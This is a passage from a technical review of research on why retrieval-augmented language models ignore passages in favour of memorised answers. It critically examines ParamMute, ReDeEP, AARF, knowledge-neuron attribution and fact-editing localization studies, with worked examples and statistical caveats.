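One explanation is that both methods fix the same questions. There may also be a practical ceiling near 70%, if many of the remaining replies are correct but worded differently from the reference answer. Either way, a model with all its FFNs working can follow the passage about as often as one with eight of them off, so these layers don't force the model to ignore the passage when they operate normally. The training may work by making the same layers less active. Measuring the activation gap again after training, with no suppression, would show whether it does.

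A comparison on the poster gives a less flattering view of suppression by itself. Huang and colleagues scored how similar each version's replies were to the closed-book answer and to the passage's answer, where 1 means identical:

| Version | Similarity to closed-book answer | Similarity to passage's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model, no passage | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Untouched model with passage | 0.63 | 0.81 |
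| Suppression only | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Full ParamMute | 0.59 | 0.91 |

Assuming that the suppressed model had the passage in its prompt, suppression moved its replies away from memory and away from the passage by similar amounts. That looks a lot like general damage, which the training then repaired. But general damage is hard to reconcile with a 5-point rise in ConR, unless the suppressed model still produces the right phrase but surrounds it with worse text. The worse text would lower a score that compares whole replies, but not one that only checks for the phrase. Reading a few dozen of the suppressed model's replies would probably show whether this is happening.

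### Against other methods

The poster also compares ParamMute with methods that don't suppress any layers. Plain fine-tuning uses the passages and the same settings as ParamMute. KAFT fine-tunes on a mixture of real and counterfactual passages. DDR samples several replies with and without retrieved text, scores them for accuracy, and trains the model to prefer the best to the worst.

The second benchmark here, ConFiQA, uses counterfactual passages, so it resembles the Taiwan test more than CoFaithfulQA does: the faithful answer is usually false.

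| Method | CoFaithfulQA ConR | CoFaithfulQA MemR | ConFiQA ConR | ConFiQA MemR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 63.4 | 10.9 | 15.2 | 21.0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 67.7 | 6.8 | 67.1 | 9.3 |
| KAFT | 69.2 | 6.9 | 71.0 | 9.7 |
| DDR | 69.5 | 6.9 | 67.5 | 10.2 |
| ParamMute | 69.6 | 6.2 | 69.8 | 8.6 |

Huang and colleagues claim on the poster that ParamMute outperforms all the baselines across datasets. That holds for MemR but not for ConR, where KAFT is 1.2 points ahead on ConFiQA. This isn't very surprising, because KAFT trains on counterfactual passages and ConFiQA tests on them. On CoFaithfulQA, ParamMute leads DDR by 0.1 points in ConR.

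Plain fine-tuning achieves most of ParamMute's improvement over the untouched model. It cuts MemR on CoFaithfulQA from 10.9% to 6.8%, and ParamMute cuts it to 6.2%. On ConFiQA, the untouched model's answers match the passage on 15.2% of questions and its memory on 21.0%, so nearly two thirds match neither. Changing only the prompt raises the share that match the passage (ConR) to 31.6%. Much of the untouched model's poor score must therefore come from something other than memory, perhaps the form of its replies.

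Neither benchmark tests what a model does when the passage doesn't contain the answer. FaithEval, another benchmark for context faithfulness, includes such passages and also passages that contradict each other. A model that has learned to always take its answer from the passage could do well on ConFiQA and badly on these FaithEval passages.

### Are the selected layers special?

Huang and colleagues also tried suppressing the attention blocks instead of the FFNs, which gave a ConR of 68.35% and a MemR of 6.81%. Suppressing eight randomly chosen FFNs gave 67.65% and 7.20%. They report that suppressing the selected FFNs also worked better than suppressing FFNs from the middle or bottom of the network, and better than removing whole layers or individual parameters.

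The interpretation of the random-layer results depends on whether those models were also fine-tuned. They probably were, since the paper presents the variants as replacements for one step of ParamMute. If so, the right baseline is the model with training only, which has a ConR of 69.47% and a MemR of 7.01%. Compared with that baseline, switching off random FFNs lowered ConR by 1.8 points and slightly raised MemR, while switching off the selected ones did not lower ConR and reduced MemR by 0.83 points. The selected layers would then differ from random ones at least in that the trained model can answer from passages just as well without them.

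If the variants were not fine-tuned, the baseline would be the untouched model, at 63.37% and 10.89%. Suppressing random layers would then have produced about four fifths of the improvement that came from suppression alone in the selected layers, and choosing layers by their activation gap would matter very little.

All these differences are small. The poster gives one number per method with no error bars, and the appendix describes a single training configuration without mentioning repeated runs. A rough calculation from the dataset sizes puts the 95% margin of error at about ±1.1 points for average ConR and ±0.6 for average MemR. For a difference between two models, these margins grow to about ±1.5 and ±0.8 if the models' errors are independent, and less if the models mostly fail on the same questions, as they probably do.

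| Comparison with full ParamMute | ConR lead | MemR reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Training only | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| Attention off | 1.19 | 0.63 |
| Random FFNs off | 1.89 | 1.02 |

Chance variation in the sample of questions would not easily explain the lead over random FFNs. It could easily explain the lead over attention, unless the two models' errors overlap a lot. Neither calculation accounts for variation between training runs or between random draws of layers. Eight layers drawn at random from 32 will include two of the selected ones on average, but a single draw could include none or four.

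The attention comparison is also uneven because an FFN in Llama 3 8B has about four times as many parameters as the attention block beside it, so switching off the same number of each removes much more of the network in the FFN case. The result is therefore weak evidence that feed-forward layers rather than attention are responsible for unfaithful answers. Switching off the selected FFNs works slightly better, by about one question in 80.

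The group may also have tuned the method to CoFaithfulQA. They chose λ = 0 after seeing that it gave the best scores on that benchmark, and they used its labels to select the layers. ConFiQA is less affected by this problem, and ParamMute still has the lowest MemR there.

### Facts or computation?

Switching off the FFNs in the selected layers greatly reduces the model's arithmetic ability, which suggests that these layers do more than store facts. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, the model scores 64.06% after plain fine-tuning but 9.93% with ParamMute at λ = 0, where the selected FFNs are off. At λ = 1, where they are fully active, the ParamMute model scores 63.70%, so nearly all of the drop comes from suppressing the FFNs rather than from the training.

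This fits poorly with the idea that suppression makes a model rely on its context. A GSM8K prompt already contains everything specific to the problem, such as the number of eggs and the price. A model that had only lost its memory of facts about the world should still be able to use those numbers.

Arithmetic may need memory too, since a model may recall that 7 × 8 is 56 rather than work it out. Small errors also accumulate over a long solution. If a problem takes five steps and every step must be right, a score of 64% corresponds to about 91% reliability per step, and a score of 10% to about 63%. Reliability per step therefore falls less than the overall score, but the drop is still large. It would be much harder to see on CoFaithfulQA, where the answer is usually a short phrase that the model can copy from the passage.

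Suppressing the layers hardly changes accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. This is weak evidence that the damage is selective, because guessing among four options scores 25% and models of this size usually do only somewhat better, so accuracy had little room to fall. A closed-book test that the model normally does well on, such as TriviaQA without passages, would be more informative about whether the layers hold facts.

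Huang and colleagues also varied the number of suppressed layers from 1 to 15. MemR kept falling as they suppressed more FFNs, but ConR dropped sharply at ten layers (more than ten, according to their poster). They infer that suppressing too many layers interferes with functions other than storing knowledge. The GSM8K results suggest that this interference has already begun at eight layers, and that questions with short answers don't reveal it. The continued fall in MemR past that point isn't evidence of greater faithfulness, because a model that can no longer answer from the passage will also give fewer memorised answers.

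*FaithfulRAG* raises a related objection to prompting and decoding methods that enforce faithfulness, arguing that forcibly suppressing what a model knows undermines its internal knowledge structure. ParamMute works on layers instead, and its damage can at least be reversed by setting λ back to 1 when there is no passage to follow. Resetting λ doesn't help when a question needs both a document and a calculation, such as working out a company's percentage revenue growth from two figures in its annual report. For such questions, it would be better to set the strength of suppression case by case, as later methods try to do.

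Memory also causes a smaller share of the errors than ParamMute's name suggests. Of 50 remaining ParamMute errors that the group examined, 11 came from the model's memory. A sample of that size is compatible with a share of about 13% to 35%, but the benchmark scores give nearly the same figure. With ParamMute, 30.46% of replies fail to match the passage and 6.18% match memory, or about one in five of the failures. Even in the unmodified model, the share was only three in ten. Replacing all of that model's memorised answers with the passage's would have raised its ConR from 63% to about 74%, and about a quarter of the questions would still have gone wrong for other reasons.

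## ReDeEP: measuring how much a feed-forward layer changes the prediction

ParamMute's activation ratio counts a layer's active neurons, but a layer can have many active neurons without changing the answer. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how far each FFN shifts the model's prediction of the next word. FFNs in the later layers shifted the prediction more in responses that the retrieved documents don't support. Sun and colleagues conclude that these layers add too much parametric memory to the residual stream.

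### The parametric knowledge score

To score one FFN at one token position, Sun and colleagues apply the logit lens to the residual stream just before the FFN, which gives a probability for every word in the vocabulary. They do the same just after the FFN, and then measure how far apart the two distributions are. If $P$ is the distribution before and $Q$ the one after, the *parametric knowledge score* is their Jensen-Shannon divergence:

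$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\ln\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\ln\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

The score is zero when the FFN does not change the prediction, and it is at most $\ln 2$, about 0.693. The score for a whole response is the average over its tokens.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, and an FFN lowers the probability of "Taiwan" from 70% to 20% and raises that of "Germany" from 20% to 70%, while "France" stays at 10%. The midpoint $M$ is 45%, 45% and 10%. The first sum is $0.7\ln(0.7/0.45) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.45) + 0$, or 0.147. The second sum is the same by symmetry, so the score is 0.147.

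Here is that FFN beside two others, for a prompt whose passage supports "Taiwan":

| What the FFN does | Taiwan, Germany, France before | After | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the context's answer with the memorised one | 70%, 20%, 10% | 20%, 70%, 10% | 0.147 |
| Replaces the memorised answer with the context's | 20%, 70%, 10% | 70%, 20%, 10% | 0.147 |
| Makes the model surer of the context's answer | 40%, 30%, 30% | 90%, 5%, 5% | 0.148 |

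Only the first FFN fits the name "parametric knowledge score." The other two favor the passage's answer but score just as high, because the divergence measures the size of a change, not its direction. Sun and colleagues call their scores intuitive proxies that may not be exact. But their conclusion about parametric memory depends on the assumption that whatever an FFN adds to the prediction comes from memory. As the background section explained, an FFN also processes the information attention has just brought in.

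The scores in the paper's plots are a few millionths, which would mean that the FFNs hardly change the prediction. The code may average over the 32,000 words in Llama 2's vocabulary, whereas the formula sums over them. Multiplying the scores by 32,000 gives values of around 0.1, which are much more believable. Averaging instead of summing would not change the correlations.

### The external context score and copying heads

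The second score, the *external context score*, is meant to measure how much the model uses the passage. For each attention head, Sun and colleagues take the 10% of passage tokens that the head attends to most, average their final-layer vectors, and compute the cosine similarity between this average and the current token's final-layer vector. A high score means that the model is generating something similar to the passage tokens the head attends to most.

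This score comes close to measuring faithfulness directly, because a response that repeats the passage will resemble it whatever happened inside the network. The paper's "chunk" version is even more direct. It splits the passage and response into segments, uses attention weights only to pick the passage segment, and compares the two segments with a separate embedding model. Such a score would probably predict hallucinations fairly well even if attention heads played no part in causing them.

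In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had a higher average score on truthful responses than on hallucinated ones. Sun and colleagues connect this pattern to what Elhage and colleagues call *copying heads*. When a copying head attends to "Taiwan", its output raises the score of "Taiwan". Researchers can look for such heads using only the weights, by checking whether the matrix that maps attended words to output scores has mostly positive eigenvalues. That matrix has a row and a column for every word in the vocabulary, so Sun and colleagues estimate this from its trace (the sum of the eigenvalues) and some bounds on the eigenvalues.

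Heads with a higher copying score tended to have a stronger link to hallucination, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.46 for two measures of that link. That leaves about four fifths of the variation between heads unexplained. As the appendix describes it, the copying score also ranks heads by the *absolute* value of the trace, so a head with a large negative trace could rank as a copying head even though it would tend to suppress the words it attends to.

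Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o check hallucinated responses from Llama 2 7B, and in 65% of cases the passage segment that the heads attended to most contained information from a truthful answer to the same question. They infer that the model usually attends to the right information but loses it before the output. They suggest that other heads, which suppress copying, may produce this loss, in which case attention would still be part of the cause.

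### Which layers score higher

The main data come from RAGTruth, a dataset of model responses in which human annotators marked every hallucinated span. It covers question answering, news summaries and data-to-text writing, such as turning a restaurant's database entry into a short description. A smaller dataset, Dolly (AC), has accurate passages and 100 responses per model. Neither had labels for Llama 3 8B, so Sun and colleagues hired three annotators to add them.

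In Llama 2 7B, the later FFNs had higher parametric knowledge scores on hallucinated responses, and the scores correlated positively with the hallucination label. The paper only plots the correlations for each layer, but its ablation study gives the correlation for the selected FFNs together, without the context score. Averaged token by token on RAGTruth, this correlation is 0.33 for Llama 2 7B, 0.37 for Llama 2 13B and 0.11 for Llama 3 8B. The FFN score therefore accounts for 11%, 14% and 1% of the variation in the label.

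The last figure is the most relevant here because ParamMute's pilot study also uses Llama 3 8B. The chunk version does slightly better on that model, at 0.17. If late FFNs were a major source of unfaithful text in Llama 3 8B, a measure of their effect on the prediction should do better than 0.17.

Sun and colleagues call the late FFNs that correlate strongly with hallucination *Knowledge FFNs*. There is no fixed list of them. For detection, the group ranked the FFNs by correlation and then searched for the number that worked best on validation data, which gave very different answers:

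| Model | FFNs in the model | Selected, RAGTruth (token) | Selected, RAGTruth (chunk) | Selected, Dolly (chunk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 17 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 30 | 5 | 1 |

A set of 30 FFNs out of 32 is too large to localise anything. ReDeEP's sensitivity analysis shows that accuracy barely depends on how many FFNs are selected. This is reassuring for the detector, but it makes the selected layers less interesting. Because ReDeEP selects one, five or thirty FFNs in Llama 3 8B, it doesn't independently support ParamMute's eight layers in the same model.

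Differences between the three RAGTruth tasks may also contribute to the correlation, much as differences between the six pooled datasets could in ParamMute. Writing a restaurant description and summarising an article probably engage the late layers differently, and hallucinations may be more common in one than in the other. A later detector, *LUMINA*, provides some evidence of such task effects. Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) had GPT-5 sort 50 hallucinations that its scores had missed, and GPT-5 attributed 64% of the misses to generally low scores on summaries. Computing ReDeEP's correlations separately for each task would show how much correlation remains within each one.

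A replication on a single kind of task makes this less of a worry. Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InterpDetect*, computed both scores for Qwen3-0.6b, a much smaller and newer model, on questions about company financial reports. They worked with single sentences, so one invented sentence didn't count against a whole response. The later FFNs again scored higher on hallucinated text, except in the final layer. The finding about copying heads didn't replicate, as there was no strong correlation between heads' copying scores and their context scores. The labels in *InterpDetect* come from automatic detectors and language-model judges, so they are noisier than RAGTruth's.

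### Amplifying and removing FFNs

Sun and colleagues also multiplied the output of the five FFNs most related to hallucination in Llama 2 7B by ten, and measured how much less probable the model's truthful responses became. As a control, they did the same to the nearest FFNs in adjacent layers. Amplifying the Knowledge FFNs raised the loss on those responses considerably more than amplifying the control FFNs.

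The control usefully compares layers at similar depths, which ParamMute's λ test did not do, but it doesn't match the size of the disturbance. If a Knowledge FFN normally adds a vector twice as long as its neighbour's, multiplying both by ten disturbs the residual stream twice as much at the Knowledge FFN. The test also used only truthful responses, so it shows that amplifying these layers can ruin a good answer. It doesn't show that the model becomes more likely to give a memorised answer, because output at ten times its normal strength could just as well produce nonsense.

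An experiment in the appendix removes FFNs instead, one at a time, and is closer to the question. Sun and colleagues used a measure of bias towards parametric memory from earlier work by Kortukov and colleagues, on up to 1,000 questions from each of three datasets:

| Dataset | Llama 2 7B | Without FFN 32 (last) | Without FFN 16 | Without FFN 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1.44% | 0.52% | −1.61% | 1.33% |
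| SQuAD | 5.10% | 1.24% | 2.18% | 3.30% |
| Natural Questions | 4.45% | 2.55% | 2.16% | none (division by zero) |

Removing any of the three FFNs reduced the bias, which fits the idea that FFNs contribute memorised answers. Removing the middle layer's FFN had the largest effect on two datasets, and removing the last layer's had the largest effect on the third. The middle layer's result fits poorly with the claim about late layers, because layer 16 of 32 isn't late. The paper groups it with the "mid-to-upper" layers. The bias was also small before any FFN was removed, and the table doesn't report how many questions each damaged model still answered correctly, so some of the reduction could come from a general loss of ability. The division by zero suggests that removing the first FFN caused such a loss.

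### Does the FFN score help detect hallucinations?

The ReDeEP detector subtracts a weighted sum of context scores from a sum of FFN scores and flags a response if the result is high. The main measure of success is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated response scores higher than a randomly chosen truthful one (0.5 for guessing).

The better version of ReDeEP reached an AUC of 0.746 on RAGTruth with Llama 2 7B and 0.824 with Llama 2 13B. The best baselines reached 0.729 (RAGAS, which has a language model check each claim against the passage) and 0.809 (a probe trained on the model's hidden states). With 450 test responses, an AUC in this range has a standard error of about 0.02, so leads of under 0.02 are weak evidence that ReDeEP is better. The leads on Dolly are larger, at 0.08 and 0.12, but Dolly has fewer than a quarter as many responses.

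The ablation study shows what the FFN score adds once the context score is known. These are the AUCs on RAGTruth:

| Model | Version | FFN score only | Context score only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Token | 0.695 | 0.723 | 0.733 |
| Llama 2 7B | Chunk | 0.618 | 0.710 | 0.746 |
| Llama 2 13B | Token | 0.721 | 0.804 | 0.818 |
| Llama 2 13B | Chunk | 0.661 | 0.723 | 0.824 |
| Llama 3 8B | Token | 0.610 | 0.734 | 0.752 |
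| Llama 3 8B | Chunk | 0.608 | 0.692 | 0.729 |

Adding the FFN score improves detection in every row, by 0.01 to 0.02 for the token version and 0.04 to 0.10 for the chunk version. Most of the 0.10 gain, for Llama 2 13B, arises because the chunk version's context score is weak in that model, which leaves more room for improvement. The best detector without an FFN score is the token version's context score, and the best combination improves on it by about 0.02 in all three models.

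On Dolly, Llama 3 8B in the chunk version is an exception. The context score alone gets 0.617, the FFN score alone 0.733 and both together 0.735, so adding the context score barely improves on the FFN score. This may well be chance, since the result comes from a single FFN and 100 responses, and the FFN score was weakest for this same model on RAGTruth.

Later detectors use the same two-part idea with different scores. LUMINA measures use of the context by swapping the passage for an unrelated one and comparing the predictions. Its internal score, for use of memory, measures how late in the network the next-word prediction settles. Yeh and colleagues found that combining the two scores beat either alone in all four models they tried, by more than 10% in Llama 2 13B. This supports pairing a context score with an internal one, but LUMINA's internal score covers attention as well as FFNs, so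 the result is only weak evidence about FFNs in particular.

In *TPA*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) split the probability of each word among seven sources, including the passage, the question, the FFNs and the network's final normalisation step. They trained a classifier on each source's average contribution to nouns, verbs, numbers and so on. The classifier beat ReDeEP on RAGTruth with all three Llama models, and also worked on Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B. (The paper's comparison on Dolly isn't usable, because the column labelled AUC gives ReDeEP's correlation coefficients.) Removing the FFN or passage features lowered accuracy, in one case by 3% for Llama 2 7B. Removing the normalisation features lowered it by almost 6% for Llama 3 8B, which is surprising if hallucination depends mainly on the relative influence of the FFNs and the passage.

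### Reweighting the components

Sun and colleagues also tried to prevent hallucinations with a method called AARF, for "Add Attention Reduce FFN". AARF computes the hallucination score at each generated token. If the score is above a threshold, it strengthens the copying heads and weakens the Knowledge FFNs. On RAGTruth, it multiplied the heads' output by 5 and the FFNs' by 0.2. Unlike ParamMute, AARF needs no training and does not change the network when the score is low.

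GPT-4o compared AARF's responses with those of the unmodified model and judged which were more truthful. Across the three models on RAGTruth, AARF won 485 comparisons, lost 319 and tied 546. On Dolly it won 77, lost 46 and tied 177, but for one model it had only 19 wins against 15 losses.

Excluding ties, AARF won about 60% of the comparisons, which is a real improvement if GPT-4o is a reliable judge. However, the prompt labels AARF's response A and the other B, and the paper doesn't mention swapping them, so some of these wins may reflect a preference for the first answer. GPT-4o also preferred AARF's response in an example where its attribution is wrong, and Sun and colleagues present this as an example of more accurate attribution. The question is how to boil potatoes for easy peeling. AARF's response recommends a drill and a toilet brush and credits this advice to passage 3, although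 it comes from passage 1. The unmodified model correctly credits passage 3 with the advice to score the skin, although it lists this step after boiling and the passage puts it before.

Even with a perfect judge, the comparison couldn't show that weakening the FFNs helped, because AARF always strengthens the copying heads at the same time. Testing each change separately would show whether it did.

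### Memory or uncertainty

The parametric knowledge score could be high on hallucinated text simply because the model is unsure. When the passage makes the next word obvious, the prediction may settle early, leaving the later FFNs little to change. Otherwise, the late layers have to change the prediction more, whether the model is recalling a fact, guessing a number or choosing between two phrasings. Lu and colleagues similarly note that a large FFN contribution is normal for words like "the" and "of" and doesn't indicate hallucination.

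To check their interpretation, Sun and colleagues compared hallucinated responses with truthful responses to questions that Llama 2 7B could also answer without the passage. FFN scores were lower in the truthful responses. But the model's predictions should be unusually certain when it can produce the answer without the passage and the passage also contains it, so the uncertainty explanation also predicts lower scores.

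ReDeEP's advantage over plain measures of uncertainty may be smaller than the original paper suggests. The paper reports that the average entropy of the model's predictions, a standard measure, has an AUC of only 0.591 on RAGTruth with Llama 2 13B, well below ReDeEP's. However, it gives the same results for this baseline with Llama 2 7B, to four decimal places, and three other baselines are duplicated in the same way. At least one set is probably a copying error. When Yeh and colleagues reran the comparison with Llama 2 13B, they got 0.768 for entropy and 0.806 for ReDeEP. With Mistral-7B the two were practically equal.

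On HalluRAG, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, entropy outperformed ReDeEP in all three models. The gap is large in Llama 2 7B (0.910 against 0.677), but the gaps in the other two could be due to chance, since the reported precision and recall imply only about 79 responses per model. Entropy should therefore be added to the regression before concluding that the FFN score contains information about memory, although these results don't prove that the score is just a measure of uncertainty.

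Tan and colleagues trained their classifier on scores from Qwen3-0.6b and used it to detect hallucinations in text by GPT-4.1 mini. It worked about as well as on Qwen's own text, with F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) of 75.4% and 74.7%. Qwen's FFNs can't have caused hallucinations that another model wrote, so their activity must reflect something about the text, most likely that it is surprising given the passage. Tan and colleagues didn't test the FFN scores separately, and only 28 of their 476 initial features were FFN scores, so the context scores may account for most of the classifier's performance. Still, a score can detect hallucinations in another model's text without measuring their cause.

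Yeh and colleagues object more generally that earlier researchers linked their scores to hallucination without checking whether the scores track the use of context or memory. They tested their own internal score by removing the passage, which should make a model rely more on memory, and the score rose in all four models. This test is a sensible minimum requirement, and researchers could apply it to ReDeEP's FFN score too. But removing the passage also makes the model less certain, so a rise in the score could reflect either reliance on memory or uncertainty. Wang (2025), in *SEReDeEP*, replaces the FFN score with the change in a probe's estimate of how uncertain the model is about its meaning. Wang claims that this improves accuracy by 3% to 10% over ReDeEP.

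A separate problem is that RAGTruth's annotators marked both text that contradicts the source and text that the source merely doesn't support. If a model invents a menu for a sandwich shop in Santa Barbara, that is a hallucination, but the model probably has no memory of the real menu, so there is no knowledge conflict. The FFNs may well have supplied the invented dishes from general knowledge of sandwiches. That is different from recalling "Germany" when the passage gives "Taiwan", and a layer could be important for one but not the other.

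Knowledge-conflict questions would allow a more direct test, because both the memorised answer and the context's answer are known. One could apply the lens before and after each FFN, as ReDeEP does, but record the change in the log-odds of "Germany" over "Taiwan". For the three FFNs in the earlier example, this gives +2.5, −2.5 and −2.6, so only the first favours memory. TPA's score also has a sign, but it measures support for whichever word the model writes, so an FFN that raises "Taiwan" by 50 points when the model writes "Taiwan" gets the same score as one that raises "Germany" by 50 points when the model writes "Germany".

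## Scoring single neurons: from knowledge neurons to context-aware neurons

ReDeEP's parametric knowledge score covers a whole FFN and ignores the direction in which the FFN moved the prediction. *Integrated gradients* is a finer measure that gives each neuron an *attribution score* for a chosen word, which is positive if the neuron helped make that word more probable. Researchers first used this method to look for neurons that hold particular facts, and later for neurons that help a model use its context.

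### Raising a neuron from zero

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, applied the method to BERT, an older model that fills in blanks. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Ireland is ___" and some neuron has activation $\bar{w}$ at the blank. Let $P(w)$ be the probability of "Dublin" when we set this neuron's activation to $w$ and change nothing else. The gradient $P'(w)$ is the rate at which that probability rises with the activation. To get the score, we raise the activation from zero to $\bar{w}$, average the gradient along the way and multiply by $\bar{w}$. In practice, a sum over $m$ evenly spaced steps replaces the integral:

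$$\mathrm{Attr} = \bar{w}\int_0^1 P'(\alpha\bar{w})\,d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{\bar{w}}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} P'\!\left(\tfrac{k}{m}\bar{w}\right)$$

Dai and colleagues used 20 steps, but four are enough for an invented example. The neuron's activation is 2, and the probability of "Dublin" is 12% when the activation is set to zero.

| Activation | Probability of "Dublin" | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 0.39 |
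| 1.0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 73% | 0.39 |
| 2.0 | 88% | 0.21 |

The gradients add up to 1.49, and multiplying by 2/4 gives a score of about 0.75. Using only the gradient at the actual activation would give 0.21 × 2, or 0.42. That is too low, because "Dublin" is already so probable at that activation that increasing it further hardly raises the probability.

The exact integral is 0.76, which is 88% minus 12%. For a single neuron, integrating the gradient always gives $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, the drop in probability from suppressing that neuron alone. Suppressing it directly would take less computation. Gradients save time only when one calculation covers many neurons. The group reports 13.3 seconds per fact with nine prompts, but raising each of BERT's 36,864 neurons separately would take over six million gradient calculations. Their program therefore almost certainly raises many neurons together,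 although the formula describes one at a time. If so, each score is a share of a joint effect, and suppressing that neuron alone could have a smaller effect, or even the opposite one.

### Knowledge neurons

The group scored neurons on 27,738 facts from 34 relations, such as a country's capital or a person's birthplace, with about nine phrasings per relation. For each phrasing, they selected the neurons that scored at least 20% as high as the top one. They then kept only those that recurred across most phrasings of the same fact, since a neuron that responds to particular wording should drop out when the wording changes. They called the remaining neurons *knowledge neurons* and found an average of 4.13 per fact, mostly in the top layers. The group had adjusted the recurrence threshold until the average fell between two and five, so the small number reflects that choice and is not a finding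 about BERT.

For comparison, they repeated the selection using each neuron's activation in place of its attribution score:

| Neurons selected by | Shared by two facts from different relations | Probability of the answer when suppressed | When doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution score | 0.09 | −29.0% | +31.2% |
| Activation | 1.92 | −1.5% | −1.3% |

The changes are relative, so a 50% probability for "Dublin" would fall to about 35%. The second row is relevant to ParamMute, whose activation ratio also measures activity. In BERT, on average, nearly half of the neurons chosen by activation for one fact were also chosen for a fact from a different relation, and suppressing the chosen neurons barely changed the answer's probability. ParamMute's comparison between groups of answers should at least cancel out neurons that are always active.

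The 29% drop is weaker evidence than it looks. A neuron's score estimates how much its activation raised the answer's probability, so we would expect suppressing the highest-scoring neurons to lower that probability. Doubling the activations is a slightly better test because it goes beyond the range over which the method adds up gradients.

A more independent test used text from web searches. Knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on passages that named both a fact's subject and its answer, with the answer masked, and 0.019 on passages that named only the subject, with random words masked. But the two sets of passages also differed in the kind of word masked, so when the answer is "Dublin", the neurons may partly respond to a missing place name. The individual examples are more convincing. The neurons for Ireland's capital were most active on sentences that call Dublin the capital,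 and much less active on one that calls it an iconic destination.

Dai and colleagues also rewrote facts by subtracting the old answer's word vector from the output vectors of about four neurons and adding eight times the new answer's. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. This shows that the chosen neurons are active at the blank and can carry a new word to the output, but not that they held the old fact, since any strongly active neuron might carry the new word just as well.

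### The same method finds grammar neurons

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar instead of facts, looking for neurons that make BERT predict "those" rather than "that" before "horses". The search found one neuron for plural words and another for singular ones, in the same upper layers as the factual neurons. It found the plural neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those".

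Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words less probable, including some, such as "several" and "both", that were not used to find it. It also made "scattered" less probable. English grammar allows "scattered rioting", but "scattered" usually comes before a plural noun, so the neuron seems to reflect which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule. Niu and colleagues conclude that FFNs store "token expression patterns" and that calling these patterns knowledge is a mistake.

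They support this with edits made by ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing one FFN's weights. The edited models gave answers that someone who believed the new facts would not give. After ROME changed Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada when the sentence began with "Ottawa". When ROME changed the right person to treat a toothache from a dentist to a lawyer, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

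One could defend knowledge neurons by arguing that finding neurons for grammar doesn't make the factual ones grammatical, since the search finds whichever neurons support the word it is given. For unfaithful answers, the dispute over the word "knowledge" also matters less than it may seem. The model could produce "Germany" from a stored fact or from a tendency to write "Germany" after words about the US and a world war. Either would compete with "Taiwan" in the passage, and suppressing the responsible neurons should help in both cases.

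Their result on the size of the effect is more damaging. Suppressing the grammar neurons changed many probabilities but overturned at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between the right and wrong form. For facts, they cite tests by Yao and colleagues in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. A handful of neurons can therefore influence an answer without deciding it, which is consistent with the background section's account that hundreds of neurons contribute to a layer's output.

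### Where a fact is and where editing works

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the assumption that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, could complete correctly, and located each one by causal tracing rather than integrated gradients. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a prompt, which in one example cuts the model's probability of answering "Seattle" for the location of the Space Needle from 92% to 0.1%. It then restores the original FFN outputs in a few neighbouring layers. The more of the lost probability this recovers, the more information about the fact those layers are supposed to contain.

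The group then edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers. At layer 6, edits worked slightly worse for facts that tracing had located there, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

The second comparison overstates the point a little. ROME's average success score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from the last layer's lower scores, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also found only a weak link between tracing and editing success with other editing methods, models and measures of success. When they tried a variant of editing designed to match tracing as closely as possible, tracing results were somewhat related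 to success, but the choice of layer still predicted it far better.

An edit can succeed even if it is not made where the fact is stored, because later layers build on the output of earlier ones and a strong enough change at any of many points will determine the final word. For the same reason, the eight FFNs that ParamMute suppresses do not necessarily store the memories. Niu and colleagues accept the evidence against tracing, but not the conclusion that understanding a model may not help to control it. They think editing fails because it changes only FFN weights, although attention is part of the same process.

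### Do different methods find the same place?

Dai and colleagues place facts in the top layers of BERT, while the ROME paper places them in the middle layers of GPT models. Both could be right, since the models differ. Chang and colleagues (2024) built two benchmarks to test whether such methods work. In one, the right answer is known in advance, and the other removes the neurons a method has found. According to a summary in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), the methods could find neurons that contribute to a memorised text, but removing them often damaged the model's memory of other texts too.

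*Memorization Sinks* (2025) compares integrated gradients with pruning. Dropping the neurons found by either method raised the model's loss on the memorised text. Integrated gradients was highly effective for artificial sequences planted in the training data, but less so for ordinary text memorised through repetition. Removing ordinary text also did more damage to the rest of the model. The answers that matter in knowledge conflicts are ordinary text too. "Germany", for example, is a common word in a familiar setting, so the neurons that support it probably do many other things.

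### A retest in GPT-2

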